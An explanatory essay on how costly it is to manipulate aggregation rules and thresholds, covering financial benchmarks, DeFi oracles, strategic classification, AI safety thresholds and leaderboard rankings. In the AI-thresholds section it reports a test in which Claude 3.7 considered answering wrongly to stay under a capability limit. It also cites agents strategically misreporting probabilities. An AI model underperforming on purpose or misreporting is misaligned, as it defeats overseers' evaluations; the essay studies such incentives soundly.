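Suppose five inputs are all at 0, someone wants the result to be 1, and moving an input by *q* costs *q*². This cost is convex, meaning that each further step costs more than the last. To raise the mean to 1, the inputs have to rise by 5 in total. Moving one input by 5 would cost 25, but moving all five by 1 costs only 5. Raising the median to 1 takes moving just three inputs by 1, which costs 3.

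Now suppose changing an input costs 1, no matter how far it moves. Moving one input to 5 raises the mean to 1, at a cost of 1. Raising the median to 1 still requires moving three inputs, at a cost of 3.

| Rule | Moving an input by *q* costs *q*² | Touching an input costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 (all five inputs move by 1) | 1 (one input moves by 5) |
| Trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest | 4 (four inputs move by 1) | 2 (two inputs move by 3) |
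| Median | 3 (three inputs move by 1) | 3 (three inputs move by any amount of 1 or more) |

The ranking reverses completely when the manipulator's costs change from *q*² to a charge per input. With *q*² costs, the manipulator spreads the push thinly, and the mean is the most expensive to push because it forces the manipulator to cover every input. A charge per input leads the manipulator to concentrate the push instead, so the median becomes the most expensive because an extreme value is useless against it.

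Hernando-Veciana considers every rule that returns the centre whenever the inputs are arranged symmetrically around it, which includes the mean, the median and all trimmed means. The paper proves that no rule in this class is more expensive to push than the mean when variable costs are convex and there are no fixed costs, and that none is more expensive than the median when there are only fixed costs.

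The cheapest way to move the mean from 0 to 1 is to raise every input by 1. Inputs that were symmetric around 0 are then symmetric around 1, so every rule in the class must also give 1. Since the same push works against every rule, none can cost more to push than the mean. The proof for the median uses the same idea. Many pushes tie as the cheapest against the median, and one of them leaves the inputs symmetric around the target.

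This would explain why the two kinds of market differ. In traditional finance, the cost usually grows with how far the price is pushed. In DeFi, flash loans mean that a manipulator pays mainly to have each distorted price recorded at the right moment. According to Hernando-Veciana, those payments can far exceed ordinary transaction fees.

### When both costs apply

Most manipulators face some of each cost. Let *k* be the fixed cost of touching an input, *c*(*q*) the variable cost of moving it by *q*, and *c̄*(*q*) = (*k* + *c*(*q*))/*q* the average cost per unit of movement. The most expensive rule to push is then a trimmed mean that drops from each end the share

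τ* = ½ (1 − *c*′(2Δ) / *c̄*(2Δ)).

Here *c*′ is the marginal cost, the cost per unit of moving an input slightly further. A higher fixed cost raises the average cost but not the marginal cost, so the ratio falls and τ* rises towards one half, the median. The formula applies when the fixed cost is large enough, relative to the target, that the distance *q* at which *c̄* is lowest is more than 2Δ.

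In this example, *c*(*q*) = *q*², *k* = 16 and Δ = 1, and there are so many identical inputs that any fraction of them can move. At *q* = 2, the marginal cost is 4 and the average cost is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, so τ* = ½(1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The rule drops the top and bottom 30 percent of inputs and averages the middle 40 percent. The table gives the cost of the cheapest push, divided by the number of inputs.

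| Rule | Cheapest push | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A quarter of the inputs move by 4 | ¼ × (16 + 16) = 8 |
| Median | Half of the inputs move by 1 | ½ × (16 + 1) = 8.5 |
| Trimmed mean, 30 percent from each end | Half of the inputs move by 2 | ½ × (16 + 4) = 10 |

The best rule costs 25 percent more to push than the mean and about 18 percent more than the median. No other rule in the class can cost more to push. When half the inputs are at 0 and half are at 2, they are symmetric around 1, so the same push would work against any of these rules at a cost of 10.

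The right amount of trimming depends on how far the manipulator wants to go. These are the results for other targets with the same costs:

| Target Δ | Best share to drop from each end | Cost, best rule | Cost, mean | Cost, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 8.5 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 10 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 12.5 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 10 |

The median is nearly ideal against a small push and the mean is poor, but the mean becomes ideal for a push of 2 because the variable cost matters more relative to the fixed 16 as the target grows. If a designer trims 30 percent because they expect a push of 1, a push of 2 would cost about 13.8, less than the 16 it would cost against the plain mean. The formula is therefore easiest to use when the designer knows which movement would be profitable, as with a loan that becomes eligible for liquidation at a known price.

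The formula is also only approximate for small panels. With five inputs and the same costs, a push of 1 would cost 41 in total against the mean, 50 against a trimmed mean that drops one input from each end, and 51 against the median. The median is slightly more expensive to push than the trimmed mean because moving it takes three of the five inputs, or 60 percent, instead of half.

### Costs that level off

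Variable costs can be concave, meaning that each further step of distortion costs less than the one before. Hernando-Veciana finds this for the cost of distorting the price in a common type of DeFi exchange pool, assuming that the manipulator later reverses the trade and so loses only the exchange's fees.

Concave costs favour trimming even without fixed costs. If moving an input by *q* costs the square root of *q*, the formula gives τ* = ¼ for every target. The plain mean does badly because the manipulator again concentrates on a single input. In the five-input example, moving one input by 5 costs about 2.2, while moving all five by 1 costs 5.

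For exchange pools of this type, the best amount of trimming also depends on liquidity. Deep pools need less trimming because it costs more to distort their prices further, while shallow pools need something close to a median.

### What the model assumes

The results showing when the mean or the median is the most expensive to push allow the honest inputs to differ, as long as they are symmetrically distributed around a single peak. The trimmed-mean formula requires them all to start at the same value. Hernando-Veciana defends this assumption for DeFi, where automated traders keep prices on different exchanges close together, and shows that small differences change the answer only slightly. The assumption would have fit LIBOR poorly in late 2008, when submissions were far apart.

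The fixed cost must also apply to each input separately. The median's advantage is that a manipulator must pay this cost for half of the inputs. If one payment changes many inputs at once, as when a broker's misleading advice influenced several LIBOR banks, the median gives much less protection than it does in the model.

Finally, the model covers only resistance to manipulation. It doesn't measure how accurately a rule estimates the true value from noisy inputs when nobody interferes. It also treats the inputs as fixed, though in practice a designer may gain more by finding inputs that are harder to distort than by changing the formula.

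### Weighting inputs by the cost of faking them

So far every input has cost the same to push. When some inputs cost more than others, the designer can give them more weight. Hernando-Veciana finds that with convex variable costs and no fixed costs, the best rule is a mean with weights proportional to each input's marginal cost. With only fixed costs, the best rule is a weighted median with weights proportional to those costs.

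Suppose that one of the five inputs is three times as expensive to distort as each of the others:

| Costs | Equal weights | Weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable (3*q*² for one input, *q*² for the others), using a mean | 5.8 | 7 |
| Fixed (3 for one input, 1 for the others), using a median | 3 | 4 |

When all inputs have equal weight, a manipulator can focus on the four that are cheap to manipulate. Weighting each input in proportion to the cost of manipulating it removes that advantage, because the cheaper inputs then have less effect on the result.

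If fixed and variable costs are in the same proportion for every input, the best rule is a weighted trimmed mean. Otherwise, different weights suit the fixed and variable costs, and nobody has yet worked out the best compromise.

Setting weights like these requires knowing the costs, which may change with the time of day or the state of the market. One way to measure them is to pay people to manipulate the inputs. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) did this for a program that makes decisions about people from their recorded behaviour. The researchers hired participants to change particular behaviours, measured how strongly they responded to payment, and built the estimated costs into the decision rule. The paper also found that manipulation can improve the program's predictions if the people who can most easily manipulate an input are the ones the program is trying to find.

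### Trade size as a stand-in for cost

A benchmark administrator seldom knows what it would cost a trader to distort a particular price, but can usually see the size of the trade. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak base each price's weight on the size of its trade, and they judge a weighting rule by both its accuracy and its resistance to manipulation.

In this model, the benchmark administrator receives prices that are noisy even without manipulation and can't fine anyone. It chooses weights to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the benchmark and the fair price, knowing that traders will respond to them. The rule must be linear, so a trade's weight can depend on its size but not on its price. This excludes medians and trimmed means, so the analysis doesn't show how they compare with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP).

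According to the two economists' World Economic Forum article, the best weights are almost zero for small trades, rise with trade size and then level off. The trader with the largest outside stake can afford the largest distorting trades, and those trades would dominate the benchmark if the weights kept rising.

They also found that eliminating manipulation is usually impossible, for instance when a small market determines payments in a much larger one, as with LIBOR. Even where the administrator could remove every incentive to manipulate, doing so would waste honest information and so make the benchmark less accurate.

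Suppose two trades each reveal the fair price with independent errors that have a variance of 1. The average of the two prices has a mean squared error of 0.5. If someone shifts the smaller trade's price by 2 one time in ten, the mean squared error rises to 0.6. Ignoring the smaller trade would end the manipulation but raise it to 1. The most accurate choice is to reduce the smaller trade's weight from 50 to about 42 percent and tolerate some manipulation. In the full model, a lower weight also reduces the incentive to manipulate.

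In a related paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik find that when people can distort the data behind a decision, the decision-maker does better by committing in advance to respond less strongly to the data than would seem best once they arrive. Without this commitment, the decision-maker will be tempted to use the data fully, and people who expect this will distort the data more.

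### Why volume weights survive

A trader can exploit the weights that level off by splitting a trade. If a trade of 100 units gets a weight of 10 and a trade of 50 gets a weight of 8, splitting the 100 into two trades of 50 raises the total weight from 10 to 16. With weights proportional to volume, splitting changes nothing, since two trades of 50 count as much as one of 100. The 2014 version of *Robust Benchmark Design* shows that if an administrator can't detect or deter splitting, the best linear unbiased rule is VWAP.

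A similar argument applies to collusion. If small trades get almost no weight, two traders with the same interest can gain influence by combining their trades into one. Under VWAP, their influence depends only on their total volume. The published paper identifies the only linear rule that resists a certain form of collusion and presents the analysis as a foundation for VWAP.

*Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2020) also supports VWAP, but with a different argument. In its model, a dealer agrees to fill a client's order at a price determined later, as in the currency-fix scandal. If the contract uses the price at the end of the period, the dealer gains by trading heavily then. If it uses VWAP, moving trades from one time to another raises the dealer's own costs by more than it raises the VWAP, because other people's trades also count towards the average.

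A price fixed in advance would be impossible to manipulate, but the dealer would then bear all the risk of price changes and charge for it. In Baldauf and colleagues' model, VWAP avoids both the manipulation and the risk if the dealer's trades move prices only temporarily and the dealer can forecast trading volumes perfectly. They show that VWAP remains nearly optimal when these conditions hold approximately. Their argument depends on plenty of outside volume, which a thin market lacks.

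### Liquidity weights and large distortions

When an oracle combines prices from several exchange pools, the money in each pool is a more direct guide to the cost of moving that pool's price. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi compare weighted means and weighted medians for such oracles in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*. They measure cost as the loss on the manipulator's trades, valued at the asset's true price. The cost of moving one pool's price by a given percentage is proportional to the pool's liquidity.

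Suppose three pools have liquidity of 10, 30 and 60, and moving all three by the same percentage costs 100 units. An equally weighted median moves once any two pools have moved, so the cheapest push costs 10 + 30 = 40. If the weights match the liquidity, the two smaller pools together have only 40 percent of the weight, so the median doesn't move until the largest pool does, and the cost rises to 60. Müller and colleagues prove that liquidity weights are the best possible for a median, whatever the size of the distortion.

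For very small distortions, liquidity weights are also best for a mean, and the weighted mean costs more to push than the median. In the example, the mean costs about 100 to push and the median 60, because the manipulator's cheapest way to push the mean is to move all the pools. The mean also cost more to push in the *q*² case, again because the manipulator had to move every input.

The mean loses this advantage when the distortion is large. In these pools, the cost of each further increase in the price rises until the price has tripled and then falls. Beyond that point, an extreme price in one small pool can become a cheap way to move the average, despite the pool's low weight. In the paper's example of one deep pool and one shallow one, weighting by liquidity means that the cost of a given distortion grows no faster than roughly the square root of the deep pool's liquidity. If the designer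 leaves out the shallow pool, the cost grows in proportion to that liquidity. No single set of weights is best for a mean at every size of distortion, whereas moving the median always requires distorting pools that hold half the weight.

If traders who profit from price differences between pools respond instantly and at no cost, all the pools end up at the same price, and every reasonable rule gives that price. The cost of moving the price then depends only on the total liquidity, which is 100 in the example, and the choice between mean and median makes no difference. Real markets fall between this case and fully separate pools, because fees and delays allow some price differences to persist. Müller and colleagues conclude that the amount of liquidity behind an oracle, and its distribution among pools, matter more than the exact formula. Duffie and Stein made a similar point about the borrowing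 behind LIBOR.

### How this differs from robust statistics

The breakdown point is a standard measure of how well a mean, median or trimmed mean resists bad data. It is the share of inputs that someone would have to corrupt to move the result as far as they liked. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of reputation scores for AI agents, notes that it is zero for the mean and about 50 percent for the median. By this measure the median always beats the mean, but in Hernando-Veciana's model the mean sometimes does better.

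This is because the two approaches limit the manipulator differently. In a classic model by the statistician Peter Huber, described in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), a fixed share of the data comes from a bad source and the rest is sound. The bad data can be arbitrarily extreme without penalty, but their share can't grow. A manipulator with *q*² costs instead moves every input a little, so there is no longer a sound majority to keep the median accurate.

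Put simply, ordinary robust statistics assumes errors that don't respond to the rule, as when a sensor fails or someone mistypes a number. Some newer work assumes a more capable opponent. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes *strong contamination*, in which an adversary can inspect the sample before replacing part of it. But for several standard kinds of corruption, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that an adversary who sees the sample is no more powerful than one who does not.

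These models still leave out the price of corrupting an input. They take the share of corrupted inputs as given, whereas in a market that share depends on the rule, the costs and the outside stake. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) shows that a modified trimmed mean is close to the best possible estimator when an adversary controls a given share of the data. It uses half the data to set upper and lower limits and averages the other half, pulling any value outside the limits back to them. The statistician sets the limits according to how much corruption to expect. In the example with *k* = 16, the best rule trims only 30 percent from each end, although the cheapest push moves half the inputs. The rule protects the signal by making false inputs expensive enough that, with luck, nobody pays for them, rather than by removing them.

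Considering motives can also make the problem easier. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) points out that people who distort data for their own benefit, unlike a pure adversary, will supply honest data if the rule gives them reason to. The median gives them that reason when each person wants the group's answer to be close to their own estimate. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3, and the second expert can bring it down to 2 by reporting −3. The median is also 3, but the second expert can't bring it closer to 2, because a lower report changes nothing and a higher one can only move the median further away. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that honesty is each participant's best policy under the median and under similar rules that pick another fixed position in the ranking.

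But this protection disappears when the expert has an outside stake. If the second expert holds a contract that pays more when the answer is higher, reporting 5 instead of 2 raises the median from 3 to 4. A bank that submitted LIBOR rates while holding a derivative position had such a stake.

The protection also weakens when each participant reports several numbers at once. The geometric median extends the median to this case by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that no minority can move it arbitrarily far, even by colluding, but that individuals can still sometimes gain by misreporting. An even broader result from voting theory, which Gordienko and colleagues apply to AI leaderboards, is that with three or more alternatives, broad classes of voting rules are all open to manipulation unless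 one voter decides everything. The theorem doesn't cover how hard the manipulation is, so comparing costs is more useful.

### When every input moves together

A mean, median or trimmed mean offers no protection if a manipulator can shift all the inputs equally with one action. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study payments to landowners for storing carbon in soil. Sensors estimate the carbon from the light that the soil reflects, and most of the models that interpret the readings give higher figures for drier soil. An owner who dries the site before the measurement can therefore be paid for carbon that isn't there. Every sensor measures the dried soil accurately, so there are no outliers to trim.

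The solution depends on the sensors responding differently to drying. Suppose the true value is 20, and each unit of drying adds 1 to the first sensor's reading and 3 to the second's. After two units of drying, the sensors read 22 and 26. Anyone who knows the two sensitivities can use the gap of 4 to work out that the owner applied two units, then subtract the effect to recover 20. If each unit added 2 to both readings, both sensors would read 24, and nobody could tell the dried site from an untouched one with a true value of 24.

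Song and colleagues prove that this difference in sensitivity is both necessary and sufficient in their model. Without it, no payment rule based only on the reports can both deter the owner and avoid paying honest owners less for storing more carbon. They tested the method on 37,280 European soil samples with eight models, simulating the effect of moisture. Rules that did not account for drying overpaid by up to 57 percent, while the new estimate stayed close to the true value on average.

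The correction makes the estimate noisier when the owner is honest, and it detects manipulation only moderately well. It also requires knowing accurately how each sensor responds, which the researchers could not confirm because they had no samples measured both wet and dry. An owner with several ways to alter the soil would be harder to catch, because the sensors would have to respond differently to each method.

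## What does a threshold add, and how can a cut-off be made less worth crossing?

A threshold can make a small change in a signal very valuable, and a small change may cost little even when a large one is expensive. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 70, passing is worth 100 to the agent, and raising a score by *x* points costs *x*². An agent whose true score is 69 can pass at a cost of 1. An agent at 61 has to spend 81 and still comes out 19 ahead. At 60 the cost equals the reward, so only agents less than 10 points below the pass mark gain by raising their scores. The overseer then sees no scores between 60 and 70 and a cluster at exactly 70.

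If the reward instead rises by 5 for each point from 60 to 80, an agent in that range stops pushing after 2.5 points, because further movement would cost more than it brings in. The pushes are smaller, but more agents make them, including a few just under 60. A compromise between the two designs has four steps worth 25 each, at 62.5, 67.5, 72.5 and 77.5. The table compares all three designs, assuming true scores are spread evenly with one agent per point.

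| Reward | Agents who push | Largest push | Total movement | Total spent on pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at a score of 70 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 333 |
| Four steps of 25 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 167 |
| 5 per point from 60 to 80 | 21 | 2.5 | 50 | 122 |

The total movement is the same only because the cost is *x*². The size of individual errors matters more. With a single cut-off, an agent who deserves 61 can score 70, and nobody can tell it from an agent who deserved 69. On the gradual scale, no score is wrong by more than 2.5 points, and most agents raise their scores by exactly that much, so the overseer can subtract it.

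The gradual scale has drawbacks. An honest agent at 65 now receives 25 despite falling short of 70, while an honest agent at 75 receives only 75. The scale also works only where the consequence can vary by degree. A fee or an interest rate can rise point by point, but a lending program that relies on a price oracle either liquidates a loan or leaves it alone.

Gradual rewards work best when pushing the score has a fixed cost. On the gradual scale, the most anyone can gain from a push is 6.25 (12.5 in reward minus 6.25 in cost), so if every push costs an extra 7, whatever its size, nobody pushes. The same fixed cost barely protects the single pass mark, because every agent up to 9.6 points below it still profits from pushing.

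Penalties that start small have the opposite weakness, in that they do little to deter slight misstatements. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers AI agents that report probabilities to a platform, which selects the top few. It calculates which report would most benefit agents just below the cut-off. With selection alone, these agents gained by crossing the cut-off in every case. Adding a score that penalises inaccurate probabilities reduced this to 28 percent of cases. Some remained because a slight misstatement barely lowers the score, while selection brings a fixed gain. A further design removed the remaining cases, provided that the platform correctly offset the benefit of selection.

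### Moving the line

An overseer who wants to accept everyone with a true score of 70 or more can set the pass mark at 80. Agents with true scores between 70 and 80 then inflate their scores to 80 and pass, while for those below 70 the gap is too large to be worth closing. The overseer accepts the right agents, even though the scores of those who started between 70 and 80 are now false.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a general theory. An overseer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes their attributes if the change costs less than acceptance is worth to them. The overseer wants decisions that are correct for the original attributes.

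In the paper's example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books in its admissions, parents can buy an attic full of books they never read. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Hardt and colleagues call costs of this kind separable, meaning roughly that the cost of a change is a value for the new state minus a value for the old one.

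When costs are separable, the overseer can do no better than to set a cut-off on the cost itself, at a level it chooses. If changing each attribute costs a constant amount per unit, the rule weights attributes by those unit costs. This resembles Hernando-Veciana's result that the inputs to a mean should be weighted in proportion to their marginal costs. In both cases, any other weighting would make some attributes or inputs less costly to change, relative to their influence, than others.

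The theory assumes that the overseer knows the costs, that everyone faces the same ones, and that changing an attribute doesn't change what the person deserves. If the costs can take any form, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. Still, on data about spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when the researchers had the costs somewhat wrong and the spammers did little gaming. Hardt and colleagues also warn against relying on a secret rule, since people can often work it out from its decisions.

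Raising the pass mark shifts the cost from unqualified agents to qualified ones. With the mark at 70, the unqualified agents between 60 and 70 spend 333 in total to reach it. With the mark at 80, the qualified agents between 70 and 80 spend the same amount. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the expected cost to a qualified person the social burden. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that any gain in accuracy over the unadjusted mark increases this burden.

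The burden can also fall unevenly. If raising a score by *x* points costs members of a second group 2*x*², it is worthwhile for them to add only about seven points. With a pass mark of 80, those with true scores between 70 and 73 then fail although they qualify. Milli and colleagues argue that the right pass mark often lies between the naive one and the most accurate one.

### Responding less, and passing some who fall short

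On the gradual scale, the overseer could subtract the distortion because all agents faced the same costs. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* examines what happens when they don't. In its model the overseer sees a score

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *η* is the agent's score without manipulation, *γ* is the agent's skill at gaming, *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate in general, and *β* is the weight the decision gives to the score. As *β* rises, differences in gaming skill account for more of the differences in scores.

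Suppose *η* and *γ* are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and *m* is 1. An overseer who expects no manipulation sets *β* at 1. Even if the overseer subtracts the average distortion, the mean squared error is then 1, no better than ignoring the scores. An overseer who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. Most of the benefit in this example comes from noticing the manipulation. However, the paper shows that the further gain from committing to a lower weight can be much larger when the best gamers tend to have the lowest true scores.

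The advice can reverse if the overseer wants to measure gaming skill, as when a student's ability to prepare for an exam predicts later success. The advice also applies only if the overseer has enough influence to change how agents behave. One college among hundreds gains little by giving test scores less weight, because students will prepare for the test anyway.

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study yes-or-no decisions. Their main example is emissions testing, where a car maker can install software that lowers emissions only during the test. The best test in their model combines a stricter pass mark with some chance of approval for those who fall short.

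To see why, suppose the test can only record scores from 60 to 80, and true scores are spread evenly across that range. Only agents at 70 or above deserve to pass, passing is still worth 100, and each point of falsification costs 5. A pass mark of 90 would keep out everyone below 70, but the scale ends at 80. With an ordinary pass mark of 80, every agent above 60 would falsify and pass.

The better test always passes a score of 80, and the chance of passing drops by 5 percentage points for each point below that. An honest agent at 65 passes a quarter of the time, which is worth 25. Falsifying its score up to 80 would bring in 100 at a cost of 75, so it gains nothing by doing so. An agent at 72 is also indifferent between a 60 percent chance of passing honestly and a certain pass at a cost of 40. The overseer would like the agent at 72 to falsify and the agent at 65 to stay honest, and can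 give each a reason to do so by adjusting the chances slightly. All qualified agents then pass, and unqualified ones pass at most half the time rather than always.

The result depends on the cost of falsification being known and substantial. When that cost is very low, the overseer has to reject some qualified agents too. When it is zero, the test can be informative only if the overseer can detect falsification. The test should then have more than two possible results, so that each result can lose value in proportion to the falsification behind it.

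### Randomness and several signals

Making the pass decision partly random can let the expected reward rise gradually with the score instead of jumping at a cut-off. Suppose passing is worth $100 and raising a score by one point through manipulation costs $5. With a sharp cut-off at 70, anyone less than 20 points below it gains by manipulating their score. If the chance of passing instead rises steadily from 0% at a score of 60 to 100% at 80, each extra point adds $5 in expected reward and costs $5, so nobody gains by manipulating.

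Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this. They judge a rule by its accuracy minus the effort it makes qualified people waste. The best random rule leaves nobody with a reason to change their score, as long as one large change never takes more effort than several small ones adding up to it. This condition fails when effort grows with the square of the change, which makes a small first change almost effortless.

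Braverman and Garg also describe two obstacles to randomizing outcomes. A law may require that people with identical scores get identical outcomes. And once agents stop manipulating their scores, the scores are genuine, so the overseer would make fewer errors by quietly returning to a sharp cut-off. If agents expect that, they will manipulate their scores again. Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the measurement instead, because an overseer can more easily commit to receiving poor information than to ignoring good information.

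An overseer can also choose the test at random. Suppose there are two equally good tests, passing is worth 100 to an unqualified agent, and the agent must spend 60 to prepare for each test. If it knows which test is coming, it gains 40. If a coin toss decides, it loses 10 on average by preparing for one test and 20 by preparing for both. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, since a random rule can put all its weight on a single fixed rule. It is strictly better if the best fixed rules still make errors and there are two of them that agents cannot game with the same response.

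Requiring a pass on both tests also raises the cost to 120, without any randomness, but honest agents fail more often. If a qualified agent passes each test 90 percent of the time independently, it passes both only 81 percent of the time. A second test also adds little if the same preparation works for both. Frankel and Kartik's model suggests relying more on signals that are harder to fake. In their example, a credit score should give relatively more weight to the length of someone's credit history than to how much of their credit they are using now, if the history is harder to manipulate.

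### Scores bunched just past a line

Sharp thresholds help investigators because pushing scores over a threshold leaves a visible cluster just past it. Researchers call this bunching, and they measure it against the smooth curve they would expect if the threshold didn't matter.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, studies New York's Regents exams, which high-school students must pass to graduate. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, with important cut-offs at 55 and 65, and for years teachers at the students' own schools marked them. The paper estimates that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40 percent of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cut-off, or about 6 percent of all the tests.

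Schools had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, which drew attention to the students who had narrowly failed. When the state ended re-marking in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80 percent. The next year, teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites, and the remaining manipulation disappeared. These two changes to the marking stopped the manipulation without moving the pass mark of 65.

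Bunching can occur without cheating. A table converts the marks on each Regents exam into a final score, and a spike appears where several marks convert to the same score. Students who retake an exam until they pass also cluster just above the cut-off. Dee and colleagues allowed for the conversion tables and counted only first attempts. They could largely rule out students as the source of the bunching because students never saw the tables and so could not aim for exactly 65.

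A cluster of scores at a cut-off doesn't show why people inflated them either. Teachers' pay and school ratings could not explain the pattern, and the researchers concluded that many teachers wanted to help students avoid the consequences of failing. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10.

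Even real manipulation doesn't necessarily mean that the wrong people passed. In the example with the pass mark raised to 80, everyone who pushed up to the line deserved to pass. Measuring bunching also takes a lot of data. Dee and colleagues had records on about 1.1 million students, whereas an AI developer may release only a few major models a year, and one model that lands just on the convenient side of a line is weak evidence of manipulation.

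### Why keep a sharp line?

With a threshold, everyone knows in advance what will happen, and an outsider can check whether the overseer followed the rule. Enforcement is harder when a rule allows several honest answers, as the LIBOR trials showed. If a contract or law specifies a number and how to measure it, a court only has to decide whether the number was reached.

A threshold also makes it easier for overseers to commit to a rule. Softer rules work only if the overseer sticks to a response that will later look mistaken. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the best weight is 0.59, but the data that result from using it would seem to justify 0.74. A company under commercial pressure can reinterpret "weigh the evidence carefully" more easily than "do not release above 70".

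Some soft rules would also be hard to defend in public. A regulator could cite Perez-Richet and Skreta's mathematics to justify knowingly approving one unsafe car in four, but the public probably wouldn't accept that for long. These advantages of a threshold depend on a number that people can measure reliably, which is harder to find for AI than for exams.

### AI thresholds in late 2026

AI laws and developers' own safety frameworks set thresholds based on computing power, revenue and capability. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers' frameworks set capability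 thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stricter precautions apply. An agent may prefer to stay below such a threshold. In a test described by Kovařík and colleagues, Claude 3.7 considered answering biology questions wrongly to keep its score under a stated 50 percent limit, but then answered correctly.

Computing power and revenue are fairly easy to check because developers keep records of their training runs and auditors already examine company accounts. But neither number measures danger directly. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and a small company can build a dangerous model. The EU rule allows for this by treating its threshold as a presumption. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. Because other evidence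 can change the outcome, the rule provides less certainty than a fixed cut-off would.

Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger, but applying them takes more judgement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

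Recent models have come close enough to CB-2 that it is hard to judge whether they cross it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November, it also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

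Much of the evidence is expert opinion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the September judgement rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Outsiders can't recalculate that finding as they could a test score, so it has the same weakness as a LIBOR submission. This isn't evidence that Anthropic skewed its judgement.

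The thresholds themselves have also changed, with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listing updated ones for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. A revision may clarify a vague threshold. But if a developer rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders find it harder to compare successive judgements, and the threshold becomes a weaker commitment.

Less depends on the CB-2 decision than if safeguards began only at the threshold, because Anthropic already applies some below it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The more precautions a developer takes before a model reaches the threshold, the less it gains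 from a judgement that the model falls just short.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this gradual approach explicit. Developers would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. In the pass-mark example, replacing one line with four steps halved the largest push worth making, from 10 points to 5, but doubled the number of agents with a reason to push. Extra warning levels would likewise make each decision matter less but give developers and their critics more borderline cases to argue about.

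## How expensive is it for a developer to push an AI leaderboard score?

First place on a leaderboard works much like a pass mark. The leading model may be only slightly better than the next one, or no better at all, but its developer gets more of the publicity. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, reports that companies often rely on them when choosing a model.

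Leaderboards take two main forms. Some combine a model's scores on fixed test sets. Others, such as Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), collect votes from users, who see answers from two anonymous models and say which they prefer.

Researchers have measured the effort needed to push leaderboard rankings by counting test sets, votes and training steps. These counts show which designs are harder to push, but nobody has converted them into money, so they can't be compared directly with a trader's losses.

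### Training on the tests

The most direct way to raise a test score is to train the model on the test's own questions. Gordienko and colleagues measure how robust a leaderboard is against a given model by the smallest number of test sets a developer would have to train that model on to bring it to first place. They assume that training on a test set gives the model a perfect score there and changes no other score.

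Suppose ten models take five tests. On every test, the leader scores 80 percent, the developer's model comes last with 70 percent, and the other eight score in between.

| Rule | Tests the developer must train on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | Two perfect scores raise the average from 70 to 82 |
| Median | 3 | The middle score has to reach 80 |
| Mean win rate | 5 | After four, the model beats 80 percent of its rivals on average, but the leader still beats 91 percent |

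Mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a model beats. Beating the leader by 20 points on a test counts no more than beating it by one, so a few perfect scores can't make up for many low rankings.

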